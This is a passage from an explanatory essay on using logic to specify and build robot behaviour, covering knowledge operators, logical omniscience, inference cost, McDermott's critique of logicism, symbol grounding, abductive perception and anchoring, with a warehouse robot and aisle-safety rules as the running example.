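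Other researchers are trying to automate the translation from law. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules in ordinary language into the logic programming language Prolog, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios from laws and regulations. Such tools could save much of the work of writing formulas. But if no court has ruled on how much faster a car must be to overtake, neither a person nor a program has a legal source for the number.

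## Where deduction is not enough and inference must be built in

A robot without a camera could drive into aisle 4 at noon, happen to meet nobody, and satisfy the aisle rule. The operator would still want to take it out of service. A stricter rule lets the robot enter only if it knows that the aisle is empty:

G(enter4 → K¬occupied4)

K is the knowledge operator of epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, and Kφ means here that the robot knows φ.

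### What the robot has to know

Computer scientists define K without assuming that the robot has a mind. The robot's internal state is whatever information it can use to choose an action, such as its memory and latest sensor readings. The robot knows φ if φ is true in every possible circumstance in which the robot would have that same internal state. Suppose its camera shows only the first ten metres of a thirty-metre aisle, which are empty. The rest of the aisle may be empty too, or Ben may be kneeling behind a pallet at the far end. The picture is the same in both cases, so the robot doesn't know that the aisle is empty, even if it is.

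Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, argues that rules about actions generally imply such requirements. If φ is a necessary condition for an action, then knowing φ is also a necessary condition, which he calls the knowledge of preconditions principle. Suppose the robot enters without knowing that the aisle is empty. Then there is a possible execution in which it has the same internal state and somebody is in the aisle. Because the robot chooses its actions from its internal state alone, it can enter in that execution too and break the original rule.

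A robot that obeys the original rule in every possible execution therefore also obeys the stricter one. The two rules differ when an inspector applies them to a single day, because only the stricter rule counts a lucky entry as a violation. Moses gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When it can't reach the rest of the bank, it has to refuse Alice, even though she has plenty of money. The bank's rule mentions only balances, but the machine needs information about them to follow it.

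An agent's knowledge also depends on how others behave. In another of Moses's examples, four computers in a row each hold a number, and the first may print only the largest of the four. It holds 75 and receives a message that its neighbour holds 100. It can't yet print 100, because the third computer might hold 150. But if each computer passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the same message is enough. With a shared clock and a suitable protocol, the first computer can conclude from a period of silence that no larger number is coming. But if there might be a fifth computer, knowing all four numbers may not be enough.

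Suppose a counter at the mouth of aisle 4 in the warehouse has registered seven people entering and seven leaving since the aisle was last empty. If there is no other way in or out, the robot has enough information to conclude that the aisle is empty, including the twenty metres its camera can't see. But no sensor reports this, so somebody has to write the code that compares the two counts. Moses distinguishes making the information available to the agent from ensuring that the agent detects that it has it.

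The stricter rule shows the designer where something is missing. The designer can supply an observation, such as a second camera at the far end, or an inference, such as comparing the two counts. The inference depends on which executions the designer considers possible. If the designer has forgotten a way in, such as the shelving, the robot will "know" that an occupied aisle is empty.

### Knowledge as part of a plan

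Robert Moore's *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1977) had combined knowledge and action in a logical theory much earlier, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every world compatible with what the agent knows. Moore's axioms, listed in a University at Buffalo course handout (2003), treat worlds as objects that variables can range over, so the theory stays within first-order logic.

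The axioms put three conditions on compatibility. The actual world is always compatible with what the agent knows, so whatever it knows is true. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. The last condition is useful in a planner because a robot that detects that it doesn't know something can decide to look. Real robots often don't meet this condition. If a dirty lens hides Ben and the program classifies the aisle as empty, the robot doesn't know that the aisle is empty, but the program has no record of that lack of knowledge.

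In *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (1985), Moore points out that most work on planning had assumed complete knowledge of the situation. Without it, an agent has to ask whether it has the information a plan requires as well as whether the plan's physical prerequisites are met. Suppose somebody has ordered pallet 7. The following two sentences differ only in the order of ∃ and K:

K ∃k In(pallet7,k)
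∃k K In(pallet7,k)

A robot can know that a pallet is in some aisle without knowing which one. To drive there, it needs to know which aisle. If it doesn't, it can still plan to check the stock list and then drive to the aisle listed there. The web page *Moore – knowledge and action* notes that Moore's formalism allows for this, since an agent can act to find out how to achieve its goal.

### Knowing every consequence

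Under these axioms the agent knows too much, because it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. If Kφ and K(φ → ψ) hold, then φ and φ → ψ are true in every compatible world, so ψ is too, and therefore Kψ holds. For example, if the robot's memory contains a public encryption key, the robot also knows the two large primes whose product is part of the key, although nobody has a practical method for finding them on an ordinary computer.

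It does little harm in the rule at the start of this section. There K¬occupied4 is only a necessary condition for entering, so a robot that fails to draw the conclusion waits outside. It does more harm in a duty such as

G((ordered ∧ K¬occupied4) → F enter4)

because this requires the robot to act on conclusions that it may have no way of reaching. Applying K to people can be dangerous. Suppose Ana has read the delivery timetable and knows the robot's speed, and it follows that the robot will arrive at 14:07. The axioms then entail that she knows it will arrive at 14:07, and a designer might rely on her to be out of the way.

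Logicians have proposed several repairs. The simplest is to read K as the information an agent has, whether or not the agent can use it. Moses uses K this way, but the designer can then no longer use K to predict what the agent will do. Kurt Konolige instead gave each agent a list of sentences and a limited set of inference rules. This lets the designer represent an agent that misses some conclusions, but the designer has to specify the rules in detail. An agent may also believe "A and B" without believing "B and A".

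Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added a notion of awareness, so that an agent explicitly knows φ only if it knows φ in the old sense and is aware of φ. This can represent any pattern of ignorance, but the designer has to specify which sentences each agent is aware of, because the logic doesn't determine this. Hector Levesque's logic of explicit belief allows situations that support both a sentence and its negation, so an agent can believe φ and φ → ψ without believing ψ. This removes the unwanted conclusions, but also some that any competent robot should draw, such as that the aisle is empty if the counts match.

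A fifth repair, algorithmic knowledge, treats an agent as knowing φ if its own procedure returns "yes" for φ. This suits a robot at the entrance to an aisle, because the designer can require the answer within 0.2 seconds. But the requirement now refers to the program that is supposed to meet it, and someone has to prove separately that the procedure never wrongly returns "yes".

### What computing an answer costs

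Suppose the robot uses a theorem prover to check whether its axioms entail that aisle 4 is empty. First-order entailment is semi-decidable, meaning it has only the one-way guarantee that Davis describes. After a minute without an answer, the robot can't tell whether the prover will eventually find a proof or whether none exists.

The designer therefore needs to set a time limit and decide what happens when it runs out. A robot that may enter the aisle only after proving it is empty will miss a delivery if time runs out, while a robot that may enter unless it can prove somebody is there will be allowed in even if somebody is. The problem is harder for default rules that apply whenever an assumption is consistent with everything else. Consistency means that no proof of the opposite exists, and for first-order logic in general, no algorithm can confirm this in every case where it is true.

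Inference in a decidable language can also be too slow. If a program has a complete list of where each person is, it can answer most questions by looking them up. Now suppose the records show only that each of twenty people is in one of two aisles. The number of possible combinations doubles with each person, reaching 2²⁰, or just over a million. No known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. People sometimes see a shortcut that a prover lacks. For example, they can see that if 21 workers are in 20 aisles, at least two share an aisle. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that with resolution, the rule behind many theorem provers, the length of the shortest proof grows exponentially with the number of aisles.

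Levesque and Ronald Brachman described the general pattern in the mid-1980s as a trade-off between expressiveness and tractability. The more a language lets its users leave unspecified, with "or", "not" and "there exists", the more cases a program may have to consider. In one of their examples, a program has to decide whether one description of a kind of thing is a special case of another. With a small description language, this takes time that grows with the square of the descriptions' length. Adding a single operator, which can narrow a relation such as "child" to "child who is a doctor", makes the problem at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast algorithm.

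A designer can restrict the language, accept that the prover will miss some conclusions, or allow it more time. Restricting the language is risky because a designer who has no "or" may write "Ben is in aisle 6" when they know only that he is in aisle 6 or some other aisle.

Moore (1982), in *The Role Of Logic In Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning*, argued that only systems based on logic and deduction had so far handled incomplete knowledge of this kind, and that probably no others could. Deduction is therefore most useful in the cases where it takes the most computation.

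### Which inference to try next

Even a fast prover needs guidance on which inferences to make. From Person(ana) it can validly derive "Ana is a person or aisle 9 is on fire" and endlessly many other useless sentences. Doyle (1987) observes in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* that the axioms alone are not enough to determine which inferences are worth making. Choosing inferences also requires expectations about where each will lead and how valuable the result would be. Two agents with the same beliefs can therefore differ greatly in competence.

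Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, make the same point about plans. Deduction can test whether a step is sound, but it cannot generate or rank candidate steps. They recall that researchers in the 1970s hoped to find one powerful general search method. None appeared, and expert systems succeeded because of the knowledge their search methods used, such as estimates of the distance to a goal.

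The warehouse shows the scale of the problem. Take a trip that consists of eight actions, with ten actions available at each step. There are 100 million sequences of that length, and the axioms of the situation calculus don't favour any of them. Golog, a programming language that researchers at the University of Toronto built on the situation calculus, lets the designer write an outline of the behaviour and leave some choices open. In the style of its later dialects, which can use sensor readings while the robot runs, the designer might write:

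```
proc fetch(x,k)
  goto(mouth(k)); look(k);
  while not K(Empty(k)) do wait; look(k) end;
  enter(k); pickup(x); leave(k)
end
```

The designer can also instruct the interpreter to choose any ordered pallet and fetch it. The interpreter uses the axioms about preconditions and effects to work out which choices are possible. If five pallets are on order, it has five options to consider. The designer has fixed the rest of the sequence, so the robot can't find a clever plan the designer didn't think of, such as asking Ana to bring the pallet out with her.

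Bobrow and Stefik recommend frameworks that provide fixed places for such knowledge. They admit that people still can't "just toss the knowledge in", because somebody has to put each piece where the program will use it. This limits McCarthy's hope that people could improve the advice taker by telling it facts without knowing how it worked.

### Conclusions that aren't deductions

Some useful conclusions don't follow from the available facts, however long a prover runs. In the following examples, the robot is waiting outside aisle 4:

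| Inference | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Seven people went in, seven came out, and there is no other way in or out, so the aisle is empty. | Only if a premise is false |
| Explanation | A forklift stands at the mouth with its engine running and nobody in it, so its driver is probably in the aisle. | The driver may have gone to the office |
| Default | The night shift normally keeps out of aisle 4, so nobody will come in tonight. | Tonight there is a stocktake |
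| Planning | Somebody has ordered pallet 7, so the robot will look, enter and pick it up. | The plan may not work, or another may be better |

Philosophers also call inference to an explanation "abduction." In 1973 Harry Pople developed a method for it and applied it to medical diagnosis. The program forms a hypothesis, deduces what to expect if it is true, tests the hypothesis, and repeats. Deduction produces the predictions, but it doesn't supply the hypothesis.

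A default inference needs no hypothesis, but new information can defeat it. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) gives the example of inferring that something has four legs because it is a cat, which is a good inference until one learns that the cat has lost a leg. Planning differs from both default inference and inference that needs a hypothesis because it ends in a decision about what to do. Deduction can confirm that a plan achieves its goal if the axioms are correct, but a person or program must first propose the plan.

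The kind of inference matters for the rule that the robot may enter only if it knows the aisle is empty. Conclusions drawn from explanations or defaults never count as knowledge as K defines it, because they could be false even with the same evidence. A robot that has only a camera with blind spots may therefore never be allowed to enter. The designer can add a counter, assume that certain cases don't occur, or replace K with a weaker condition such as high probability, and each option involves deciding how much risk to accept.

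### McDermott's critique

Drew McDermott had been a prominent advocate of logic in AI and had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic. In *A critique of pure reason* (1987) he rejected the programme that Hayes had set out in his "Naive Physics Manifesto". He first reconstructed the case for it, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs need a great deal of knowledge.
2. Programs must represent this knowledge somehow.
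3. People can and should write the knowledge down before they write the programs.
4. The notation needs a semantics, and the only candidate is Alfred Tarski's, which defines truth under an interpretation.
5. This semantics justifies deductions, so the method is useful only if a lot of reasoning is deductive.

McDermott rejected the assumption that a lot of reasoning is deductive. In one of his examples, a person works out whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain, which takes knowledge about bending wire, holes and keys that might slip off. He denied that people prove such plans will work. If most useful conclusions aren't deductions, then a list of what the axioms entail is poor evidence that the axioms capture what people know. Logicists therefore lose their way of checking their results without writing a program.

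He considered six defences of the programme and rejected them all. One was that deduction is an idealization of real reasoning, and another was that logic serves only to settle the vocabulary. Neither helps if most of the reasoning that uses the vocabulary is not deductive.

A third defence was to add a metatheory, a set of axioms about how to use the other axioms. McDermott replied that the metatheory would have to be so detailed in each case that "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". A fourth defence was that logic programming had succeeded, and McDermott objected that people often mistake logic programming for logic. He answered the defence based on nonmonotonic logic with the shooting problem, in which the formal rules failed to predict an obvious death.

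### What the replies concede

McCarthy concedes the least. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, he accepts the idealization defence but says researchers still need to understand how people set up and maintain an idealization. He rejects the metatheory defence, arguing that the original axioms have to be right anyway. He agrees that inferring what caused an empty soda cup to be where it is involves something besides deduction, but holds that deduction is an essential part of the inference.

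His answer about plans is the most useful for specification. Within a simplified description of a situation, people do something very like proving that a plan will work, but they need other kinds of reasoning as well to judge whether the description fits the world well enough. Anyone who has proved that a controller satisfies a formula still has to make the same judgment about the description used in the proof.

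McCarthy put most of his hope in nonmonotonic reasoning, but Lifschitz's example in McCarthy (1986), *Logic in AI*, shows how much the designer has to add. Action 1 puts block A on block B, and action 2 puts block B on block C. A block can't move if another is on top of it, so if action 1 succeeds, action 2 fails. Each action succeeds unless something is abnormal. Minimising abnormality allows the expected outcome, but it also allows action 1 to fail for no reason and action 2 to succeed.

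McCarthy traces the difficulty to the axiom a1 → ¬a2, where a1 and a2 mean that actions 1 and 2 succeed. The axiom is logically equivalent to ¬a1 ∨ ¬a2, where the order of the actions doesn't matter. The other axioms also treat the two actions alike, so a method that depends only on which interpretations make the axioms true can't prefer the expected outcome. The designer has to take account of which side of the arrow each sentence is on, as Prolog does, or write explicitly about causes. The designer therefore has to build in the direction of inference, which supports McDermott more than McCarthy admitted.

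Doyle largely agrees with McDermott that reasoning isn't mostly deductive, but thinks McDermott gave up too much. Doyle describes a default as a preference for making a certain assumption, and preferences are easier to compute with than nonmonotonic logic. This description fits the operator's choice between presuming an aisle empty and presuming it occupied well, because the operator has to weigh delay against injury. Doyle also wants designers to keep specifying before they program, and to specify preferences and plans as well as beliefs.

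Bobrow and Stefik reject that practice. They report that AI programmers find missing knowledge by building a program, having an expert compare its behaviour with what the expert would do, and starting again. They rely only on their own experience, but it fits the history of the egg-cracking axioms, in which variants of the problem kept exposing gaps. A designer can combine the two approaches by writing the aisle rule first and then finding its gaps in a simulator, where errors can't hurt anyone.

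Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, first asks what logicism is, and the answer affects how much of McDermott's critique applies to specifications. If logicism means running a theorem prover for most of a system's reasoning, the critique is damaging. If the designer only wants to state which entries into an aisle count as violations, it hardly matters how much of the robot's reasoning is deductive. The critique applies again once the designer tries to write down everything the robot must know to avoid those violations.

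### Meaning and inconsistency

Birnbaum's *Rigor mortis* (1991) replies to Nils Nilsson's defence of the logical approach to AI. Birnbaum credits logicians with drawing attention to what a system knows and which concepts it uses. His main objection is to Tarski's semantics as an account of what a machine believes. Nilsson had written that a deduced sentence often adds no information about the world, because it excludes no interpretation that the earlier sentences allowed. Birnbaum points out that this view, a form of logical omniscience, leaves no problem to solve in applying old knowledge to a new purpose, although Nilsson's case for explicit knowledge rested on machines being able to apply it that way.

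In Birnbaum's view, a representation gets its meaning from the role it plays in an organism's thinking, perception and action. The concept of a prime number therefore means something different to him than to a number theorist, because he draws fewer conclusions with it. This is plausible for minds but doesn't suit a specification. If "occupied" meant whatever makes the robot stop, a robot that stopped for pallets but drove at people would never break the aisle rule, because an aisle with people in it wouldn't count as occupied. The operator needs a meaning that doesn't depend on how the robot uses the word.

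His objection about inconsistency is harder to answer. If a set of beliefs contains a contradiction, no interpretation makes all of them true, so by the logician's standard a single bug can make a whole knowledge base meaningless. Every sentence also follows from a contradiction, as happened when the tracking software's axioms conflicted with Ana's reach into a second aisle. Requiring the robot to prove that an aisle is empty before entering was meant to be cautious, but from inconsistent axioms its prover can derive that any aisle is empty, so the robot can enter any of them.

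In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) considers such conflicts normal in any organization. People work with many small theories, such as a sales forecast or a simulation of a circuit, and each should be internally consistent. But one theory may entail that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant is safe on a certain day, and another that it isn't. Deduction can't settle which is right, so Hewitt recommends debate and negotiation. He still values deduction within one theory because anybody can check a proof from its text alone, at another time and place.

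A designer can follow Hewitt by keeping the staff records and the camera system as separate theories and letting the robot enter only if both entail that the aisle is empty. A contradiction within the staff records then can't override the camera. The robot may spend more time waiting, and somebody still has to resolve each disagreement.

### An eel in a tank

The strongest evidence against McDermott comes from cases where deduction is enough even though people know very little. Davis and Marcus (2013) point out in *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information* that anyone can infer that an eel will stay in a closed fish tank without knowing how eels swim. Readers can follow a story about a beetle trapped under someone's hand even if they don't know whether a beetle is an insect, a worm or a small jellyfish.

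A short proof shows how this works for the eel:

1. The eel is inside the tank now. Suppose that it is outside at some later time, and that the tank has stayed closed and intact throughout.
2. Things move continuously, so the eel can't have jumped from inside to outside.
3. To get out, it must therefore have passed through the material of the tank.
4. Two solid objects can't occupy the same space, so this is impossible, and the eel is still inside.

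The proof doesn't mention the eel's shape, strength or speed, or the size of the tank, all of which a simulation would need. For some of these inferences, Davis and Marcus need only the order of events, not how long they last.

The same proof can help the warehouse robot. Suppose aisle 4 has wire mesh from floor to ceiling on its open sides and a gate at its entrance. If nobody was inside when the gate closed, and it has stayed closed, nobody is inside now. The robot then knows the aisle is empty without seeing any of it, which satisfies the rule about knowledge.

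This shows that useful deductions exist, but not that most reasoning consists of them. Davis and Marcus give detailed proofs of five sample inferences, but had run only one of them in a theorem prover, SPASS. People chose the examples and wrote the axioms, including the frame axioms, which they had to write by hand because the theory is too weak to justify assuming that nothing changes unless an action changes it. Davis and Marcus expect people and machines to combine deduction with simulation, analogy and trained skills. For the fenced aisle, deduction can be used only after something else has established that the aisle was empty when the gate closed and that the gate has stayed closed since.

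## Tying logical symbols to what a robot senses

The proof that the fenced aisle is empty starts from the premise that nobody was inside when the gate closed. A theorem prover can use that premise without any information about which things in the warehouse are people. No number of axioms can fix what the symbol Person refers to, so something else has to connect it to the people in the warehouse.

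### Swapping Ana with a pallet

Take a world of three objects: Ana, a pallet, and aisle 4. Ana is in the aisle and the pallet isn't. Leaving out time, the designer writes

Person(ana), ¬Person(pallet7), In(ana,aisle4), ¬In(pallet7,aisle4)

Now swap Ana and the pallet wherever they occur in the interpretation:

| Symbol | Intended interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ana | Ana | the pallet |
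| pallet7 | the pallet | Ana |
| aisle4 | the aisle | the aisle |
| Person | true of Ana only | true of the pallet only |
| In | holds between Ana and the aisle | holds between the pallet and the aisle |

Person(ana) is still true, because ana now names the pallet and Person applies to it. The other three sentences also stay true. So does ∃p (Person(p) ∧ In(p,aisle4)), although the "person" in the aisle is now the pallet.

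Any other sentence in these symbols also keeps its truth value under the swap. A simple sentence does so because the names and the predicates change together. "Not", "and" and "if… then" depend only on the truth values of the parts they connect, and "for all" and "there exists" range over the same three objects as before. An extra axiom that is true under the intended interpretation is therefore also true under the swapped one. Hayes's plan of writing many axioms about each concept can exclude interpretations with a different structure, such as one in which pallets float in mid-air, but it can't exclude the swapped interpretation.

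The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this argument famous in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), where he reinterpreted a sentence about a cat on a mat to be about cherries and trees. One objection is that the swapped In is an artificial relation, since the pallet "is in" the aisle only because Ana is really there. Adding an axiom that In means physical containment doesn't rule out the swapped relation, because the words in that axiom can be reinterpreted too. Putnam's critics answer that a causal connection can fix what a word refers to even if no sentence describes that connection. This answer is convincing for a robot, because the cable from its camera is a physical connection, and reassigning the predicates on paper doesn't change what the camera points at.

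Davis counts a symbol as grounded in the real world if a human reader of the knowledge base can say what it means. That is enough for a specification that people read and discuss. But no human interprets the symbols for the robot. If its software implemented the swapped interpretation, the robot would wait for pallets and drive at Ana, and every proof would still be valid.

### Harnad's problem

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how symbols could have meaning that belongs to the system itself and doesn't depend on the people who interpret them. He compared a purely symbolic system to somebody trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more Chinese words.

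Harnad's answer was to connect the most basic symbols to perception. A system first forms analogue copies of what its sensors receive, then learns which features of those copies distinguish one category from another. The names of these categories are its elementary symbols, and it can use them to define other symbols. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the description "a striped horse" before seeing a zebra. Harnad suggested using neural networks to learn the features.

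The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed doing without most of the symbols. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued for robots whose sensors drive their actions through layers of simple behaviours, using the world itself in place of a stored description. Luc Steels used communication between agents to tie words to objects, and declared the problem solved (Steels 2008). In his experiments, one agent uses a word for an object in view, another guesses which object it means, and both adjust their associations depending on the result. After many rounds, the agents share a vocabulary that none of them had at the start.

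Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had set a stricter test in their 2005 review of fifteen years of research. They required that a solution presuppose no meanings, whether built in or supplied from outside, and concluded that none of the proposals they examined met this condition. Steels's agents, for example, play a game whose rules and measure of success come from people.

A warehouse operator needs less. The operator already knows what "person" means and needs the robot's software to apply its "person" symbol in the same way, so that whenever the software treats aisle 4 as empty, no human being is there. The robot doesn't have to mean anything by its symbols for this purpose. The designer can therefore supply as much of their meaning as necessary, provided that the symbols are reliably connected to the world.

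### From a bump to an object

Shanahan, in *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation*, proposed building this connection with abduction, or inference to an explanation. The designer writes axioms that predict sensor readings from objects, and the robot looks for objects that would have produced the readings it got. If B stands for the general axioms about action and space, E for the axioms about the sensors, N for the robot's movements and R for the readings, the task is to find a map M such that

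B ∧ E ∧ N ∧ M entails R

In a simplified version of his example, the robot is a disc with a radius of 0.5 m, and its centre is 1 m inside aisle 4. It starts driving straight ahead at 1 m/s, and after three seconds both front bump switches close.

1. The program records the movement and the readings: Happens(go,0), Happens(switch1,3) and Happens(switch2,3).
2. The axioms about motion entail that the robot's centre is 4 m inside the aisle after three seconds, if nothing has stopped it earlier.
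3. The axioms about the sensors state that a collision happens when the robot moves and an object blocks its way, and that a collision directly in front closes both switches.
4. The program hypothesises an object, A, whose near side is 4.5 m inside the aisle.
5. Deduction confirms the hypothesis as an explanation: the robot's front edge reaches 4.5 m after three seconds, so it hits A and the switches close at that moment.

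Shanahan also requires an explanation to entail that the switches close at no other time. Otherwise the program could invent an obstacle that the robot hit earlier and shift the real ones to fit.

He keeps the collision and the closing of the switches as separate events, although merging them would have simplified the axioms. He does this because a solid object stops the robot, and the sensor reading is only the last effect in the chain. The robot's theory therefore describes a physical world to which the sensors give imperfect access.

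Shanahan says that the symbol A is grounded in Harnad's sense when the robot produces it in this way, and that A also gets meaning from the theory. The grounding claim is plausible for A, because a particular object closed the switches and caused the program to create the symbol. It is less convincing for the predicates "occupies" and "blocked", because the designer supplied them along with the axioms that use them, whereas Harnad wanted the system to extract its categories from experience. Shanahan also raised the question of grounding about his egg-cracking axioms, where it is harder to answer because a robot that only bumps into things can't tell an egg from a stone.

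The aisle rule has the same problem. Either a person or a pallet would close the switches, so the readings support only "there is an object at 4.5 m". To infer Person, the robot needs sensors that respond differently to people than to other objects, and axioms that describe the difference. For a camera, designers now usually leave this inference to a trained classifier.

### Noise and rival explanations

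The collision has infinitely many explanations. Object A might be a thin board or a crate three metres deep, and its far side might have any shape. In a longer version of his paper, Shanahan explains that the robot may receive data from only a small part of an object's surface, which leaves the object's size unknown.

Explanations also differ in what they include where the robot has no readings. Shanahan uses circumscription to make space empty by default, so a map contains only the objects there is a reason to include. This keeps nonexistent furniture off the map, but it also leaves off Ben, who is kneeling beyond the reach of every sensor. A designer who wants the aisle rule to hold would have to reverse the default for people.

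The first paper on the bump switches assumes perfect motors and sensors. Shanahan (1997), in *Noise, Non-Determinism and Spatial Uncertainty*, drops both assumptions for the Khepera, a miniature robot with eight infrared proximity sensors. He adds an error to the robot's speed and to each sensor value, specifying only that it lies within fixed bounds. In the warehouse example, suppose the speed is 1 m/s with an error of at most 0.05 m/s. After three seconds the robot has travelled between 2.85 and 3.15 m, so the near side of A lies between 4.35 and 4.65 m inside the aisle. The map records this range instead of a point, so one explanation covers a set of slightly different arrangements.

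The Khepera's sensors return values from 0 to 1023 that fluctuate even when nothing moves. With a single threshold, values fluctuating around it would make an object seem to appear and disappear repeatedly. Shanahan therefore uses two thresholds, and the program registers an object when the value rises above the higher one and free space only when it falls below the lower one. He points out that the value also depends on an object's size, shape, orientation and reflectiveness, so it can't be converted directly into a distance.

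The bounds are environment assumptions like those in the formula for following distance. If a wheel slips on spilled oil and the real error is 0.3 m/s, the program can still find an explanation, but with A in the wrong place.

Vision makes the choice among explanations harder. Shanahan's *A Logical Account of Perception Incorporating Feedback and Expectation* describes a camera image of a wooden block with two differently coloured halves, one of them barely visible in shadow. The edge detector finds a few strong lines, which fit a smaller block better than the real one. Raising the detector's sensitivity across the whole image would reveal the missing edges, but also so many lines from the table's grain that the program couldn't interpret them all.

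His solution is to let each hypothesis predict further edges and to raise the sensitivity only where it predicts them. In his example, two hypotheses, H1 and H2, each predict four of six features. Each feature has a strength between 0 and 1, and only those above 0.4 count at first. H2 starts slightly ahead, 0.58 to 0.54. But H1 predicts a faint feature with a strength of 0.36, which is enough to confirm a prediction, while H2 predicts one with a strength of 0.20, which is too weak. After one round of feedback, H1 leads 0.58 to 0.56, and the final scores are 0.80 for H1 and 0 for H2.

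Shanahan concedes that these scores look ad hoc and offers probabilities as an alternative. Every feature that a hypothesis fails to explain must be noise, and every failed prediction must have some special cause, such as poor light. Let each such excuse have probability p. In the example, H1 needs one excuse and H2 needs three, so if exactly one of them is true and they were equally likely at the start, the probability of H1 is

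p/(p + p³) = 1/(1 + p²)

This is about 0.99 if p is 0.1, and 0.8 if p is 0.5.

In the warehouse example, let H1 be the hypothesis that a jacket is hanging on a rack, and H2 the hypothesis that Ben is standing behind it. A program that acts on the best explanation would treat the aisle as empty in both cases. If the robot must know that the aisle is empty, even a 0.01 probability that Ben is there keeps it out. An operator who accepts a high probability instead must trust that the list of hypotheses is complete, because the calculation gives no probability to an explanation that nobody included.

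### What ran on a robot

Shanahan tried the first method on the Rug Warrior, a cheap wheeled robot with three bump switches and 32 kilobytes of memory. Shanahan designed an algorithm, proved it correct relative to the logical account, and based a C program on it for a number of experiments. The robot ran no theorem prover. The account of the Khepera's noisy sensors was still being implemented when it was published. The vision method ran as software intended for LUDWIG, a humanoid robot then under construction, and Shanahan described the first experiments as promising.

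Before the work on LUDWIG's vision, Shanahan's *Reinventing Shakey* described an implemented system that uses theorem proving to interleave sensing, planning and acting on a real robot. The title refers to Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s and early 1970s that planned its actions with logic. Shanahan and Randell's *A Logic-Based Formulation of Active Visual Perception* formalizes how a humanoid robot learns more about objects by interacting with them. *Perception as Abduction* (2005) combines attention, active perception and data from several sensors in one theory.

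In the public review of Shanahan's *A Logical Account of the Common Sense Informatic Situation for a Mobile Robot*, Paulo Santos objected that logic-based abduction is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. Shanahan answered that this concerns the worst case, and that a robot's actual problems may belong to an easier class that nobody has identified yet. He added that a robot has to interrupt long computations anyway to look at the world again. This defence is fair for a robot that can safely abandon a calculation, but the designer has to make sure that the robot is standing still, or can stop, when it does so.

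Another reviewer, Chitta Baral, remarked that a robot infers events such as a switch closing from a change it registers in something like a resistor, rather than sensing them directly. Wherever the designer starts the logical description, it depends on some lower-level physical process that the axioms don't describe.

### Keeping hold of an object

*An Introduction to the Anchoring Problem* (Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti, 2003) defines anchoring as creating and maintaining the correspondence between a symbol and the sensor data that come from the same physical object. This problem is narrower than Harnad's because it concerns individual objects and the designer specifies which measurements fit which predicates. For instance, the designer might define "blue" as a range of hues.

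An anchor contains a symbol, a percept (the data that the perceptual system attributes to one object) and an estimate of the object's properties, such as its position and colour. Three operations maintain it. Suppose the robot has to fetch a blue box, box7, from aisle 4:

- **Find** creates the anchor. The program compares the description "blue box in aisle 4" with what the camera shows and links box7 to a matching percept.
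- **Track** updates the anchor while the box stays in view. The program predicts where the box will appear in the next image and looks for it there.
- **Reacquire** restores the link after the robot has lost sight of the box. The program predicts the box's present properties from the old ones and from what it knows about intervening events, then searches for a match.

Suppose there are two identical blue boxes, and Ben exchanges them while the robot is charging. The robot returns, finds a blue box at the predicted position, links box7 to it and delivers the wrong box. This is a physical version of the earlier swap that left every sentence about Ana and the pallet true, and neither the stored sentences nor the camera reveals it. Visible labels would solve the problem if the robot read them each time. If both boxes are in view and the program detects that both fit the description, the robot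 can also go and look for a difference. *Recovery Planning for Ambiguous Cases in Perceptual Anchoring* (Mathias Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot that plans actions to find out which candidate is the right one.

The aisle rule applies to anyone, but a robot that tracks individuals to work out whether an aisle is empty still has to tell them apart. Suppose Ana and Ben are wearing identical reflective vests, and Ana steps behind a rack in aisle 4. Ben, whom the camera hasn't detected yet, walks out from behind it, and the program attaches Ana's symbol to him. When he leaves the aisle, the program records that Ana has left. Since it has no record of anyone else, it treats the aisle as empty while she is still inside.

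### A machine that stores no symbols

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling took a different approach at the research institute SRI International. *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986) describes machines as situated automata, physical devices whose internal states change in response to their surroundings. A state carries the information that φ if φ is true in every situation in which the machine could be in that state. The knowledge operator K is defined in the same way. The designer uses logic to reason about the machine and its surroundings without having to put formulas in the machine.

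Take a counter connected to a pair of light beams at the mouth of aisle 4. It adds one when somebody crosses inwards and subtracts one when somebody crosses outwards, and the robot's motor can run only while it reads zero. Let n be the counter's value and h the number of people in the aisle. The designer proves by induction that n = h. Both are zero at the start, and each crossing changes both by the same amount. When the counter reads zero, the aisle is therefore empty. The proof needs several facts about the environment:

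- Nobody is in the aisle when the operator sets the counter to zero.
- People can enter and leave only through the mouth.
- They cross one at a time, and the beams register each crossing in the right direction.
- Nothing except a person changes the count.
- The counter keeps its value until the next crossing.

If a driverless forklift carries a pallet out while Ben is inside, the fourth fact no longer holds. The counter drops from one to zero and the robot may drive in. The robot's own crossings would cause the same problem unless the circuit ignores them.

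Rosenschein and Kaelbling also wrote a tool called Ruler to automate part of this work. It takes a description of what the inputs mean, facts about the environment and a condition to be tracked, and tries to construct a circuit whose state carries the required information.

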